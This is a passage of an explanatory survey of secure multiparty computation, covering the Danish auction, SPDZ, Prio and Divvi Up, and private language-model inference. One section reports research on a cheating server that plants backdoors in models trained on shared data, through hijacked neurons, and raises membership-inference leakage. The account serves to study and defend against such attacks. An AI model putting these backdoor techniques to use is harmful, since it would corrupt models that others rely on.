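- Server 2 doesn't know the second. It adds 30 and subtracts a third of 3, and gets 42, or 11.
- Server 3 doesn't know the third. It adds twice 30 and half of 6, and gets 76, or 14.

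These are the shares 8, 11 and 14 from the earlier example. Each server lacks one mask, so it can't work out the quantity. But a computer generates the masks from short keys, so the secrecy of the bids depends on computational assumptions, which Shamir's scheme doesn't need on its own.

The auction received bids from 1,229 farmers. On 14 January 2008, a representative of each organisation inserted a USB stick with the organisation's private key into a laptop and typed a password. The three laptops, connected by a local network, then computed the price and the quantity each farmer would trade. The farmers traded about 25,000 tons of production rights.

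According to Talviste's *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (2015), the computation took about 30 minutes, most of it spent decrypting the shares. Bogetoft and colleagues didn't time the auction itself, because they had told the farmers exactly what they would compute and didn't want to compute anything else. Instead, they timed tests with random bids on the same laptops. With 500 or more bidders, decryption took longer than the search for the price. With 1,229 bidders, the servers had to process about 9 million numbers.

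The organisers asked farmers who had just bid whether they agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important. Of those who answered, 35% agreed strongly, 43% agreed, 18% didn't know and 3% disagreed. The survey didn't measure how many would have stayed away or bid differently without confidentiality. Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that a cheap electronic exchange would have attracted Danisco and DKS whether it was secure or not. They thought MPC helped mainly by sparing the two sides a long negotiation over who could see the data and who would be responsible for a leak.

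The protocol protected the bids only against semi-honest servers. None of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of active cheating, and none wanted to be responsible for storing the bids. The organisers also left out protection against farmers who might rewrite the program to submit malformed bids, because they thought this was too unlikely to justify the extra cost.

Farmers traded contracts through the same system again in later years. Talviste also describes a less successful arrangement in Estonia, where an association of IT companies used MPC to compare its members' finances in 2011. Three companies hosted the servers, but one person administered all the servers and might have been able to reconstruct the original figures. After two rounds, the association's board decided it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method.

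### What the output reveals

At the end of the auction, the servers recovered the clearing price and the quantity each farmer would trade at that price. All three organisations therefore learned one of the 4,000 quantities in each bid and could infer something about the rest. For example, if a farmer bought 10 tons, he would have bought at least 10 at any lower price. MPC doesn't prevent such inferences from the agreed output.

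When only two people compute their average salary, each can work out the other's salary from the result. If the average is 70,000, the one who earns 60,000 can double the average and subtract her own salary to get 80,000.

Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, calculated how much the average salary of a larger group reveals about one member. They measured the attacker's uncertainty about that person's salary before and after it sees the average. The attacker can subtract the salaries it already knows, so the target is protected only by the other participants whom the attacker doesn't control. With five such participants and a typical distribution of salaries, the attacker is left with more than 95% of its original uncertainty. Keeping 99% takes 24 such participants. These figures are averages over possible salaries, and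 someone with an exceptionally high salary may be more exposed because that salary dominates the total.

Repeating the computation can undo this protection. If six people's salaries add up to 400,000 and the total is 320,000 when the group repeats the computation without one of them, the two totals reveal that she earns 80,000, even though she took no part in the second run. Baccarini and colleagues found that, with two runs, the protection is best when about half of the other participants are the same in both. The second run then reveals about 30% as much as the first. To stay within the same limits after two runs, even if the overlap is somewhat above or below half, they recommend 7 other participants instead of 5 for the 5% limit, and 33 instead of 24 for the 1% limit.

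### The Boston wage-gap study

Baccarini and colleagues chose average salaries because of the Boston Women's Workforce Council's pay study, whose designers had recommended at least five contributors. *Secure multi-party computation for analytics deployed as a lightweight web application* describes the study's software, which the Council first used in 2015 and 2016. Its developers built it for organisations with little expertise and no special equipment. The software mostly adds up payroll figures, so it avoids the computationally heavy comparisons that the Danish auction needed.

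The latest published round covers 2025. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) uses 125,000 employee records from 101 organisations, or about 11% of employees in the metropolitan area. Women earned 12 cents less for every dollar men earned, compared with 21 cents less in 2023. The racial wage gap grew from 27 to 31 cents over the same period.

Part of the change in the gender gap came from a fall in men's pay. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who analysed the data with the Council's staff, said the data couldn't explain that fall. Employers take part voluntarily, so changes in which employers contribute may also affect the figures. The Council collects the data every two years, which limits what anyone can learn by comparing rounds, because subtracting one total from another exposes a contributor only if the other contributors' figures stayed the same.

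## SPDZ: a protocol that detects cheating parties

Any of the three servers in the Danish auction could have altered the price without reading any bids. If one had added a large number to its share of total demand, demand would have looked higher than it was, and under the protocol the other two could not have detected the change.

SPDZ (pronounced "speeds") is a protocol for parties who can't rely on one another to follow the rules. Damgård, Pastro, Smart and Zakarias published it in 2012 in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*. SPDZ keeps an honest party's input secret even if all the other parties are malicious and work together. The others have almost no chance of making the honest party accept a wrong result, but they can stop it from getting any result.

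SPDZ uses additive sharing, so recovering a secret takes every party's share. In the preparation phase, which can happen days before anyone has an input, the parties generate shared random numbers. In the computing phase, they use up these numbers as they compute on the inputs. Finally, they check that nobody has tampered with the values they *opened*, meaning the values they recovered in public by pooling their shares.

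### Multiplying with a prepared triple

The auction's method of multiplying by resharing works only if most of the parties don't collude. SPDZ instead uses a method devised by Donald Beaver. In the preparation phase, the parties generate a *Beaver triple*, which consists of shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. No party knows any of the three numbers.

Suppose the parties want to multiply x = 7 by y = 3, and the triple is 2, 5, 10. They open the differences x − a = 5 and y − b = −2. Since x is a + 5 and y is b − 2, the product is

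xy = c + 5b + (−2)a + 5 × (−2) = 10 + 25 − 4 − 10 = 21.

The formula multiplies the secret numbers a and b only by the public numbers 5 and −2, so each party can apply it to its own shares. *MOZAIK* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing data from internet-connected devices, uses the same formula with three servers. The table shows the calculation for two parties working modulo 31.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum modulo 31 |
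|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 18 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 25 | 3 |
| a | 11 | 22 | 2 |
| b | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| c | 17 | 24 | 10 |
| x − a | 9 | 27 | 5 |
| y − b | 10 | 19 | 29, or −2 |
| xy | 11 | 10 | 21 |

For the last row, party 1 computes 17 + 5 × 30 − 2 × 11 − 10 = 135, which is 11 modulo 31. Party 2 computes 24 + 5 × 6 − 2 × 22 = 10. Only party 1 subtracts the final 10, because it would be counted twice if both parties did.

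The random a masks x, so the parties learn nothing about x from the opened 5. As with the random numbers in additive sharing, the parties can use each triple only once, so a computation with a million multiplications needs a million triples.

### Tagging every value

Triples alone don't stop cheating. Party 2 can change its last share from 10 to 11, and the parties will recover 22 instead of 21. To detect this, SPDZ attaches an authentication code, or *tag*, to every shared value. The parties hold shares of a random number α that none of them knows. The tag on a value x is αx, and each party holds a share of it along with its share of x.

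Suppose α is 9, and the parties' shares of it are 14 and 26. The tag for 21 is 9 × 21 = 189, which is 3 modulo 31. If party 2 raises the value by 1, it also has to raise the tag by α, which is 9. It knows only its own share, 26, which is compatible with every possible α, so it has to guess α and succeeds with probability 1/31. Changing the value by a different amount doesn't help. A change of 2, for example, requires adding 2α to the tag, and modulo a prime each possible α gives a different 2α. With a prime close to 2⁶⁴, the chance of success is about one in 18 billion billion.

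This argument holds only if the modulus is prime. Processors naturally work modulo powers of two, which makes those moduli attractive for large computations, but Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* that simply switching to a power of two lets a cheater succeed half the time. For example, suppose the parties work modulo 32 and a cheater adds 16 to a value. The tag should then rise by 16α, which is 0 modulo 32 if α is even and 16 if α is odd. A cheater who leaves the tag unchanged therefore escapes detection whenever α is even. Giving the shares and tags s extra binary digits that aren't part of the value reduces the chance of undetected tampering to roughly (s + 1)/2ˢ.

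The tags remain valid as the parties compute. The tags for x and y add up to the tag for x + y, and multiplying the tag for x by a public number gives the tag for x times that number. To add a public number to a value, each party adds that number times its share of α to its share of the tag. Beaver's formula uses only these operations, so the parties can calculate a tag for xy from the tags on the triple.

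Inputs get their tags in a similar way. If a party wants to enter 7, the others send it their shares of a prepared random number, say 30, that already has a tag. The party publishes 7 − 30, which is 8 modulo 31, and everyone adds 8 to the shared 30. The parties now hold tagged shares of 7, and the one that entered it can't change it afterwards.

### The final check

Suppose the parties have opened 21, and their shares of its tag are 28 and 6. Each party multiplies 21 by its share of α and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. Party 1 gets 13 and party 2 gets 18. These add up to 31, which is 0 modulo 31, so the value matches its tag.

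If party 2 cheated and the parties opened 22 instead, the same calculation gives 30 and 23. The check fails because their sum, 53, isn't a multiple of 31. But party 2 could pass the check by waiting for party 1 to announce 30 and then announcing 1. To prevent this, each party first publishes a *commitment* to its number, which hides the number but prevents the party from changing it later. The parties reveal their numbers only after both commitments are public.

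In the 2012 version, the parties opened α during the check, so they needed a new key for the next computation. A 2013 revision by Damgård and colleagues keeps α secret, as in the example.

For a million multiplications, the parties open two million differences, and checking each one individually would be slow. Instead, after opening them all, the parties draw a random coefficient for each difference and check a single weighted sum. A cheater must choose its changes before it knows the coefficients, so the changes are very unlikely to cancel out in the sum.

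The parties run this check before they open the result, because a cheater could have tampered with the computation so that the result reveals another party's input. If the check succeeds, they open the result and check that too. If either check fails, the honest parties abort. With more than two parties, they know that someone cheated but not who.

### Preparing the triples

Most of the work in SPDZ goes into making triples, because no party may know the numbers they contain. The parties use *somewhat homomorphic encryption*, which lets anyone add encrypted numbers, and multiply them a limited number of times, without decrypting them. Each party encrypts a random contribution to a and another to b. Adding the contributions and multiplying the totals gives an encryption of c. The parties hold shares of the decryption key, and together they turn the encrypted c into shares without any of them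 seeing c. They make the tags by multiplying the encrypted values by an encrypted α.

A malicious party might corrupt a triple while the parties are making it, so that c is 11 instead of 10. The tags wouldn't reveal this, because they would be valid for 11. The parties therefore test each triple by sacrificing a second one, such as 4, 6, 24.

1. After making both triples, the parties draw a random number, say 3. They multiply a and c of the first triple by it and get 6, 5, 30.
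2. They use the second triple to multiply 6 by 5. The differences are 2 and −1, and the result is 24 + 2 × 6 + (−1) × 4 + 2 × (−1) = 30.
3. They subtract one 30 from the other and open the difference. If it is 0, they keep the first triple and discard the second.

If c had been 11, the parties would have compared 33 with 30. If both triples are wrong, the errors cancel for only one value of the random number, and the cheater can't predict which number the parties will draw.

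This phase doesn't depend on the inputs, so the parties can do it whenever their computers are idle. Researchers have also made it much faster. *Overdrive* (Keller, Pastro and Rotaru, 2017) reports that a 2016 protocol called MASCOT was about a hundred times as fast as an earlier implementation of SPDZ. The paper's own protocol uses a simpler encryption scheme that supports only addition. For two parties, it was 6 times as fast as MASCOT on a local network and 20 times as fast over a long-distance connection.

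### How many corrupted parties a protocol can tolerate

SPDZ tolerates the largest possible number of corrupted parties, but protocols that tolerate fewer can offer stronger guarantees. *Unconditionally Secure Computation with Reduced Interaction*, by Damgård, Nielsen and colleagues, summarises the limits for protocols that need no computational assumptions. The journal version of Lindell's survey, *Secure Multiparty Computation* (2021), also covers the case without an honest majority. In the table, n is the number of parties and t the number of corrupted ones.

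| Limit | Corrupted parties are | Largest t when n is 10 | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t < n/2 | semi-honest | 4 | private channels between all pairs of parties | perfect secrecy and a correct result for everyone |
| t < n/3 | malicious | 3 | private channels | perfect secrecy and a correct result for all honest parties |
| t < n/2 | malicious | 4 | private channels and a broadcast channel | the same, with a small chance of failure |
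| t ≤ n − 1 | malicious | 9 | problems that attackers can't solve in practice | secrecy, and either a correct result or an abort |

The first limit comes from multiplication, which takes 2t + 1 shares, as in the Danish auction.

The second limit arises because correcting false shares takes two extra shares for each false one. Here k is t + 1, and all t corrupted parties may submit false shares, so correction takes (t + 1) + 2t = 3t + 1 shares in total.

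If the honest parties can recognise and discard false shares, the t + 1 honest shares are enough, so 2t + 1 parties suffice. But a cheater has a small chance of forging the codes used to recognise false shares, so the security is no longer perfect. The honest parties also need the broadcast channel, because without it a malicious party could tell different parties different things.

SPDZ is therefore not always the best choice. If at most four of ten parties are malicious, a protocol with the third guarantee always delivers the result, whereas in SPDZ a single malicious party can stop everyone from getting it. SPDZ is safer if a fifth party is malicious, because it still protects the other five when the third guarantee no longer applies.

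### Why fairness needs an honest majority

SPDZ is not *fair*, meaning that corrupted parties can get their outputs even when the honest parties do not. When the parties open the result, one of them can wait for everyone else's shares, learn the result, and then refuse to send its own share.

Sending the result one digit at a time doesn't solve the problem, because one party will always be a digit ahead. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no exchange of messages can solve it in general, by showing that two parties who don't trust each other can't toss a perfectly fair coin.

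Suppose Alice commits to a random bit, Bob announces a random bit, and Alice then reveals hers. The coin is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Alice knows the outcome before she reveals her bit. If she wants a 1 and the outcome is 0, she can stop responding, and Bob has to toss a coin by himself. The joint toss gives 1 half the time, and Bob's own toss gives 1 another quarter of the time, so Alice gets a 1 with probability 3/4.

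Cleve's proof covers every protocol. At each point, Alice and Bob each have a *default bit*, the outcome they would settle on if the other stopped responding. Before they exchange any messages, their default bits are independent, so if both bits are fair, they agree half the time. At the end they always agree. If the protocol has r rounds with two messages each, some message must raise the probability of agreement by at least 1/(4r).

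Suppose Alice is due to send this message and wants Bob to end up with 0. She follows the protocol until she is about to send it, then looks at her default bit. If it is 0, she sends the message, which makes Bob's default bit more likely to match hers, and then quits. If it is 1, she quits without sending it, before Bob's bit can move towards 1. To push Bob towards 1 instead, she could use the opposite rule. One of the two rules shifts Bob's outcome by at least half of the 1/(4r).

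Cleve found that even if the default bits aren't fair at the start, some cheater can always shift the probability by at least 1/(8r + 2), where r is the number of rounds. With 100 rounds, that is about an eighth of a percentage point. This may be harmless in practice, and Cleve described a protocol in which the bias shrinks as the number of rounds grows. But the bias can't shrink faster than 1/r, and cryptographers normally require an attacker's advantage to fall much faster.

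The result extends to larger groups. Two people can run any ten-party protocol by each playing five of the parties. One of the two can bias the coin, so a coalition of five of the ten parties can too. With an honest majority, the attack fails because the honest parties hold enough shares to finish without anyone who quits.

Some recent protocols get around this limit by adding a helper assumed to be semi-honest. In the design by Wang, Chang and colleagues, the helper generates the random masks that hide the values and releases the masks for the result only if the check succeeds, so either all the parties get the result or none do. But the helper knows every mask and each party knows every masked value, so the helper and any one party could together read all the inputs.

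In *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference*, Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025) use a helper to identify cheaters and continue without them. If a server submits a share that doesn't match its earlier commitment, the others can report it. The helper verifies the accusation and publishes a key that lets the other servers recover the cheater's true share without starting again. This works when up to n − 2 of the n servers are malicious. If the helper exposed the shares of n − 1 servers, the last server would have every share and could read the input.

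### Attacks on training with semi-honest security

Many systems for training machine-learning models on secret data protect only against semi-honest parties, because this is more efficient. In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) showed that a cheating server can do serious damage with little effect on the model's accuracy. This weakens the argument, often made by the systems' designers, that a company running a server wouldn't risk its reputation by cheating because an attack would noticeably reduce accuracy.

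In their main scenario, clients split their training data into shares and send these to several servers, which train a model without seeing the data or the model. In nearly all semi-honest protocols, a malicious server can add a number to the result of any multiplication, as party 2 did when it turned 21 into 22. The server must choose this number without knowing the values it is changing.

Training consists of many small adjustments to the model's weights. In simple models, each adjustment is the product of the model's error on an example and one of the example's features, so the malicious server can add its own adjustment to this product. Because it can't see the weights, it first trains a similar model on its own data and works out which adjustments would plant a *backdoor* in it. A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that contains a certain trigger.

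The researchers tested this on logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, with three datasets. The backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of inputs with the trigger. In these tests and in others that targeted particular examples, accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percentage points on average. Neural networks needed a different method, because two networks can behave alike but have very different weights. The server instead took over a single neuron and made it respond to the trigger. This also worked almost every time, and accuracy fell by at most 4 points.

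A malicious server can also make the finished model leak more about its training data. If the server tampers with the training step for one record so that the model learns a wrong label for it, that record is easier to identify later. On one dataset, an attacker who wrongly flagged only one in a thousand records from outside the training data could identify 76% of the records used in training, compared with 3% without the tampering.

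Other attacks were easier to notice because they made the model less accurate. The server could multiply the adjustment for one image by 10,000, which turned the model's weights into a near-perfect copy of that image but left the model no better than random guessing. In another test, five US states contributed census data, and an attack on California's records reduced the model's accuracy by 7.2 points for California and 2.7 points for the other states.

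The researchers simulated all these attacks on small models without actual cryptography, so the results don't show how well the attacks would work on a large model. But they do undermine the argument that poor accuracy would expose a cheater.

SPDZ's tags would detect these attacks, because the server would also have to change a tag for every number it adds. They wouldn't detect a client that submits poisoned training data, since SPDZ accepts any input. In one test, poisoned data made a neural network trained to classify images of clothing misclassify 36% of the attacker's targets, without any server breaking the protocol.

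### The cost of malicious security

Wang, Chang and colleagues estimate that protocols with SPDZ's level of protection are about ten times less efficient than those with weaker security. They also compared their own system with two recent ones that protect against malicious parties without a helper. On image-recognition neural networks of up to 110 layers, their system was 2.3 to 6.8 times as fast as the other two over a local network and 1.3 to 5.6 times as fast over a long-distance one. Its accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original neural networks' accuracy.

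Trusting a helper accounts for only part of this speed. The new system also replaces comparisons with polynomials and retrains the networks to suit, while the two older systems compute comparisons exactly, which is slow on shares. The measurements are therefore a rough guide to how much speed a user gives up to avoid trusting a helper.

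## Prio: checking an input nobody may read

SPDZ detects a party that alters a value during the computation, but it accepts whatever value a party enters at the start. This is a serious weakness when a company collects statistics from millions of phones, because an attacker can own a phone and make it send anything. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system in which each phone splits its report among a few servers, which learn only the totals. The servers can also reject a malformed report without reading it.

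### Counting phones without reading their answers

Suppose a phone maker wants to know how many phones have a certain medical app. Each phone holds a 1 if it has the app and a 0 if it doesn't, and splits this number into additive shares for two servers. The table shows this for three phones, using arithmetic modulo 31.

| | Answer | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 1 | 22 | 10 |
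| Phone B | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| Phone C | 1 | 17 | 15 |
| Total modulo 31 | 2 | 17 | 16 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The totals, 17 and 16, sum to 33, which is 2 modulo 31, so two phones have the app. A real system needs a prime larger than the number of phones, or the count could wrap around to 0.

A single hostile phone can ruin this count. If a million phones take part and 10,000 have the app, a phone that shares the number 1,000,000 raises the total to more than a million. Its shares look as random as everyone else's, so neither server can detect the false value. The phone maker would realise that a count larger than the number of phones is wrong, but it would probably believe the result if the phone had shared 5,000 instead. An app's developer might do this to make the app seem popular and get it onto the app store's home page.

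Apple and Google had used a different method, in which each phone randomly flips its answer with a fixed probability before sending it to the company. The company sees every answer, so no phone can count for more than one. But if phones flip only 10% of answers, most of the answers the company sees are true, and if they flip 49%, the noise can hide the result. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh calculated that with a million phones, 1% of which have the app, the company would wrongly conclude about a third of the time that none do.

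### A test for zero or one

The product x(x − 1) is 0 if x is 0 or 1. Modulo a prime, it isn't 0 for any other x, because a product is a multiple of a prime only if one of its factors is. For example, if a phone shares 20, the product is 20 × 19 = 380, which is 8 modulo 31.

The servers can compute this product on shares with a Beaver triple and open only the result. They get 0 for every honest phone, whichever answer it gave, so they learn nothing else about the answer.

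The same test works for larger numbers. Suppose a car reports its speed, which must be between 0 and 255 km/h. It shares the speed and the speed's eight binary digits, which are 10110100 for 180. The servers test that each digit is 0 or 1, then check that the digits represent the reported speed, here 128 + 32 + 16 + 4. A car can't report 100,000 km/h, because eight binary digits can't represent a number above 255.

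For a question with several options, the device secret-shares a list with a 1 for its choice and a 0 for the rest. The servers check that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries add up to 1, so a device can't choose two options or count one twice. Some statistics don't suit this approach. For example, if there are as many possible values as devices, finding the exact median requires reports whose size grows almost in proportion to the number of devices.

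The difficulty is that a survey with 434 true-or-false questions needs 434 multiplications for each person who answers, and each multiplication uses up a triple. Making triples takes more work than any other part of SPDZ.

### Replacing many multiplications with one

In Prio, the device does the multiplications itself and sends the servers a proof that it did them correctly. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call this a *secret-shared non-interactive proof*, or SNIP, because each server receives only a share of it. The servers can check the proof with one multiplication, no matter how many the device did.

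Suppose a phone answers two questions with 1 and 0. It has to show that 1 × 0 = 0 and 0 × (−1) = 0 without revealing the answers to the servers.

1. The phone chooses a polynomial f for the left-hand factors, so that f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 0, and a polynomial g for the right-hand factors, so that g(1) = 0 and g(2) = −1. It also draws random values for f(0) and g(0), say 4 and 5. Each polynomial now has three fixed points, which determine a parabola.
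2. The phone multiplies the two polynomials to get h. The values h(1) and h(2) are the results of the two multiplications. The phone sends the servers shares of its answers, of f(0) and g(0), and of the coefficients of h.
3. The servers draw a random number, say 5, and check that f(5) × g(5) = h(5). They can compute shares of f(5) without exchanging messages, because f(5) is 6 × f(0) − 15 × f(1) + 10 × f(2), and they have shares of all three values. They compute g(5) and h(5) in a similar way. Only the product of f(5) and g(5) requires a multiplication on shares.
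4. The servers open h(1) and h(2) and accept the report if both are 0.

Suppose a hostile phone answers 1 and 20. If it computes h honestly, h(2) is 8 and the report fails the last step. The phone can instead send a false h, such as the one an honest phone would have sent, for which h(1) and h(2) are both 0. But then h is not the product of f and g. The table shows step 3, modulo 31, if the hostile phone draws the same random values, 4 and 5.

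| | Honest phone | Hostile phone |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1 and 0 | 1 and 20 |
| f(5) | 9 | 23 |
| g(5) | 20 | 3 |
| f(5) × g(5) | 25 | 7 |
| h(5) | 25 | 25 |

The hostile phone would have passed if the servers had drawn 0, 1, 14 or 21, because f × g and the false h agree at those points. Two different polynomials of degree 4 or less can agree at no more than four points, so there are no others. The phone has to send h before the servers draw a number, so it can't choose h to match f × g at that number.

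In general, a malformed report with M multiplications passes with probability at most (2M + 1)/p. For the survey with 434 questions and a prime close to 2¹²⁸, this is less than one in 10³⁵.

The servers still need one triple for the multiplication in step 3, and the phone supplies that too. In SPDZ, no party may know the numbers in a triple because they mask other parties' data, but here they mask only data the phone already knows. A hostile phone can send a false triple, but this only shifts the result of the check by a fixed amount. To hide a false h, the phone would have to choose a shift that cancels the error at a point the servers haven't drawn yet. The servers also multiply the error by the random number before they open it, so a fixed shift can't cancel it at every point.

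The servers exchange only a few hundred bytes per report, regardless of the number of multiplications, but the device's upload grows with that number because h has more coefficients. In tests by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, a device needed 26 milliseconds of computation for the 434-question survey, and a group of servers processed each submission in under 2 milliseconds on average. With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a comparable system using conventional proofs was 267 times slower.

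### Which parties Prio protects against

Prio keeps reports secret as long as at least one server is honest, even if all the others are malicious and control many of the devices. But the totals are reliable only if every server is honest. A malicious server can add any number to its total, or make the other servers reject an honest device's report.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh chose not to protect the totals against malicious servers because that protection would have slowed the system and weakened its privacy. They argued that a deployment might have millions of devices but only a handful of servers with known operators, so people could remove a faulty server by other means.

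### Well-formed and truthful reports

A phone without the medical app can share a 1 and pass every test, because the SNIP proves only that the number is 0 or 1, not that it is true. Likewise, a parked car can report 180 km/h. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh therefore aim to ensure that hostile devices can affect the result only by misreporting their own values. Each phone that misreports can change the count by at most 1.

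A better proof could not close this gap. A phone that has the app and a phone that falsely reports having it can both split the number 1 into shares by the same procedure, in which case the servers receive data with the same probability distribution from each. Reading the answers wouldn't help the servers either, because they would see a 1 in both cases.

Servers can check a hidden input for any property that they can write as a computation on that input, and for no other. They can check whether x is 0 or 1, but not whether the phone has the app, because that depends on the phone and not on x. Requiring a signature on each input helps only if the signer knows the facts and the servers can trust the signer.

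This agrees with the definition of security that compares a protocol with a trusted party, which allows participants to submit any input. Prio still lets devices submit anything, but it computes a different function. The trusted party would add up the inputs that are 0 or 1, including a 1 from a device whose true value is 0, and ignore the rest.

The property can be more complex than a range. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe a variant for companies that want to run a secret spam filter on the reports. A device can't prove that its report passes a test it doesn't know, so the servers run the filter on the shares instead. This is slightly less efficient, and it protects the reports only against semi-honest servers. The filter makes the same mistakes on shares as it would on readable text. Servers could look for manipulative arguments in the same way, but someone would first have to write a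 program that recognises them.

### Deployments

Mozilla's *Testing Privacy-Preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2018) describes early experiments with Prio in the Firefox browser. Prio's first large deployment came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Apple and Google phones could warn people who had been near an infected person. Health authorities wanted to know how well the warnings worked. In 2020, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit, joined Apple, Google, the MITRE Corporation and the US National Cancer Institute to build a system that used Prio to collect statistics about the warnings.

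To make collusion harder, the partners put the two servers under different organisations and in different companies' clouds. But Geoghegan (2022) explains in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* that a program in Amazon's cloud then needed four exchanges of credentials to read a file in Google's, and a mistake in setting up any of them could have undermined the privacy the cryptography provided. Secrecy also made the system hard to test, because corrupted intermediate results look exactly like correct ones.

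ISRG reported that the service had processed over 12 billion metrics by December 2021, when ISRG renamed it Divvi Up. In October 2023, Mozilla announced that it would use Divvi Up in Firefox. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) gives slow websites as an example of the problem Mozilla wanted to solve. Firefox reported how long pages took to load but not which sites they belonged to, because naming the sites would have revealed people's browsing history. Mozilla's engineers therefore couldn't see when a particular site suddenly slowed down.

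Pitman (2023) reports in *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* that one share of each report goes to a Divvi Up server and the other to a server run by Mozilla, which also receives the final totals. A user who doesn't trust Mozilla therefore depends on ISRG, which runs Divvi Up, to keep its shares to itself. Mozilla argues that ISRG's reputation depends on doing so.

Geoghegan and Jones (2026) report in *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* that Divvi Up has processed 4.5 billion reports in more than three years of continuous operation, with peaks of 450 million a week. They estimate that running one of the two servers costs about $2,000 a month for 100 million reports a week, or less than $5 per million reports. They recommend combining the system with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that the published totals reveal little about any one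 person. Prio adds no noise, so its totals can expose one person's answer by subtraction, as average salaries can.

### Standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, is working on a standard for running such systems. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how devices upload their shares and how the servers, of which there must be exactly two, check and combine them. The working group had planned to submit the protocol for publication in December 2023, but the latest version (number 20, dated 21 October 2026) is still a draft. The IETF lists it as needing another revision and waiting for a document it refers to.

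A companion document, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), covers the cryptography. It defines a family of protocols that let servers detect invalid reports without seeing them, including a version of Prio called Prio3. The latest draft is dated 14 August 2026. ISRG (2025) described both drafts as in the final stages of becoming proposed IETF standards, but the companion document comes from the IETF's sister research organisation and is due to be published as informational, not as a standard.

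## Language models run by servers that never hold the whole prompt

Prio's servers mostly add numbers. A language model also has to apply nonlinear functions to millions of intermediate results, which makes it much harder to run on shares. *Private inference* means running a machine-learning model on servers that don't learn the user's input. In the two-server version, the user splits a prompt into shares, and the servers compute the model's answer without either seeing the text.

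### From a prompt to shares

The user's computer first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up the list of numbers that represents each token. If the model is public, the computer can do this without help. Many of these numbers are fractions, but secret sharing works with whole numbers, so the computer multiplies them by a power of two and rounds the results. With a factor of 16, for example, 0.75 becomes 12. The computer then splits each number into two additive shares and sends one to each server.

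The model passes these numbers through a series of layers. Much of the work in each layer is multiplying numbers by the model's weights and adding the results. If the weights are public, each server can do this with its own shares without sending any messages, just as the Danish servers added up the bids.

In the *attention* step, which relates the tokens to one another, the model multiplies hidden numbers by other hidden numbers. The servers use Beaver triples for this, as in SPDZ.

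The remaining steps are nonlinear, so the servers can't apply them to their shares separately. For example, 20 and 17 are shares of 5 modulo 32. If each server squared its share, the results would add up to 400 + 289 = 689, which is 17 modulo 32 instead of 25. Even rounding is a problem. With a factor of 16, 0.75 and 1.5 are stored as 12 and 24, which multiply to 288. Their product, 1.125, should be stored as 18, so the servers have to divide a hidden number by 16. Dividing the shares separately can give the wrong answer, because the shares may add up to more than the modulus.

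After the last layer, the servers hold shares of a score for each possible next token. They send the shares to the user, who adds those for each score to recover it, then picks a token. Each additional token requires another pass through the model.

### Sharing a function

*Function secret sharing* splits a function between two servers. Each server gets a key that it can apply to any public number, and the two results are shares of the function's value at that number. Neither key alone reveals the function.

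A simple use is ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose the servers work modulo 32, where 0 to 15 stand for themselves and 16 to 31 for −16 to −1. They hold shares of 29, which stands for −3.

1. Before the prompt arrives, a dealer picks a random mask, say 10, and gives the servers shares of it. The dealer also writes a table with rows 0 to 31, putting a 1 in rows 10 to 25 and a 0 in the others. Rows 10 to 25 are the ones that a number from 0 to 15 can reach when the servers add the mask. The dealer splits every entry into two shares and gives each server one share of each.
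2. The servers add their shares of the mask to their shares of 29 and open the sum, 39, which is 7 modulo 32.
3. Each server looks up row 7. If the entries are 19 and 13, they add up to 32, so the servers now hold shares of 0.
4. They multiply this hidden 0 by the hidden 29, using a Beaver triple, and get shares of 0.

If the hidden number had been 5, the servers would have opened 15. Their entries in row 15 might be 27 and 6, which are shares of 1, and the product would have been 5. The servers learn nothing from the opened number, because the mask is random.

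The table needs a row for every possible number, which is over four billion rows for 32-bit numbers. Function secret sharing compresses the table into two short keys, one for each server, and each server uses its key to compute only the entry it needs. This works for simple functions, such as one that is 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere. The compression relies on pseudorandom numbers, so the secrecy depends on a computational assumption.

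The servers can use each mask only once, as with the random numbers in additive sharing, so each prompt needs a large number of keys. BERT-base, a small language model, has 12 layers. For a prompt of 128 tokens, each layer applies GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, to 128 × 3,072 numbers, so GELU alone requires 4.7 million masks across the 12 layers.

### Compiling nonlinear steps with FuseFSS

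Engineers have usually designed a separate protocol for each nonlinear step. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a compiler that generates these protocols from a common pattern. A programmer describes a function as a set of intervals with a simple polynomial for each. ReLU uses 0 for negative numbers and x for the rest, while a curved function needs more intervals.

The compiler produces at most two lookups for each function. One returns shares of the polynomial's coefficients for the interval that contains the hidden number, and the other returns shares of the answers to any comparisons the step needs. The servers then evaluate the polynomial on shares without learning which interval they used.

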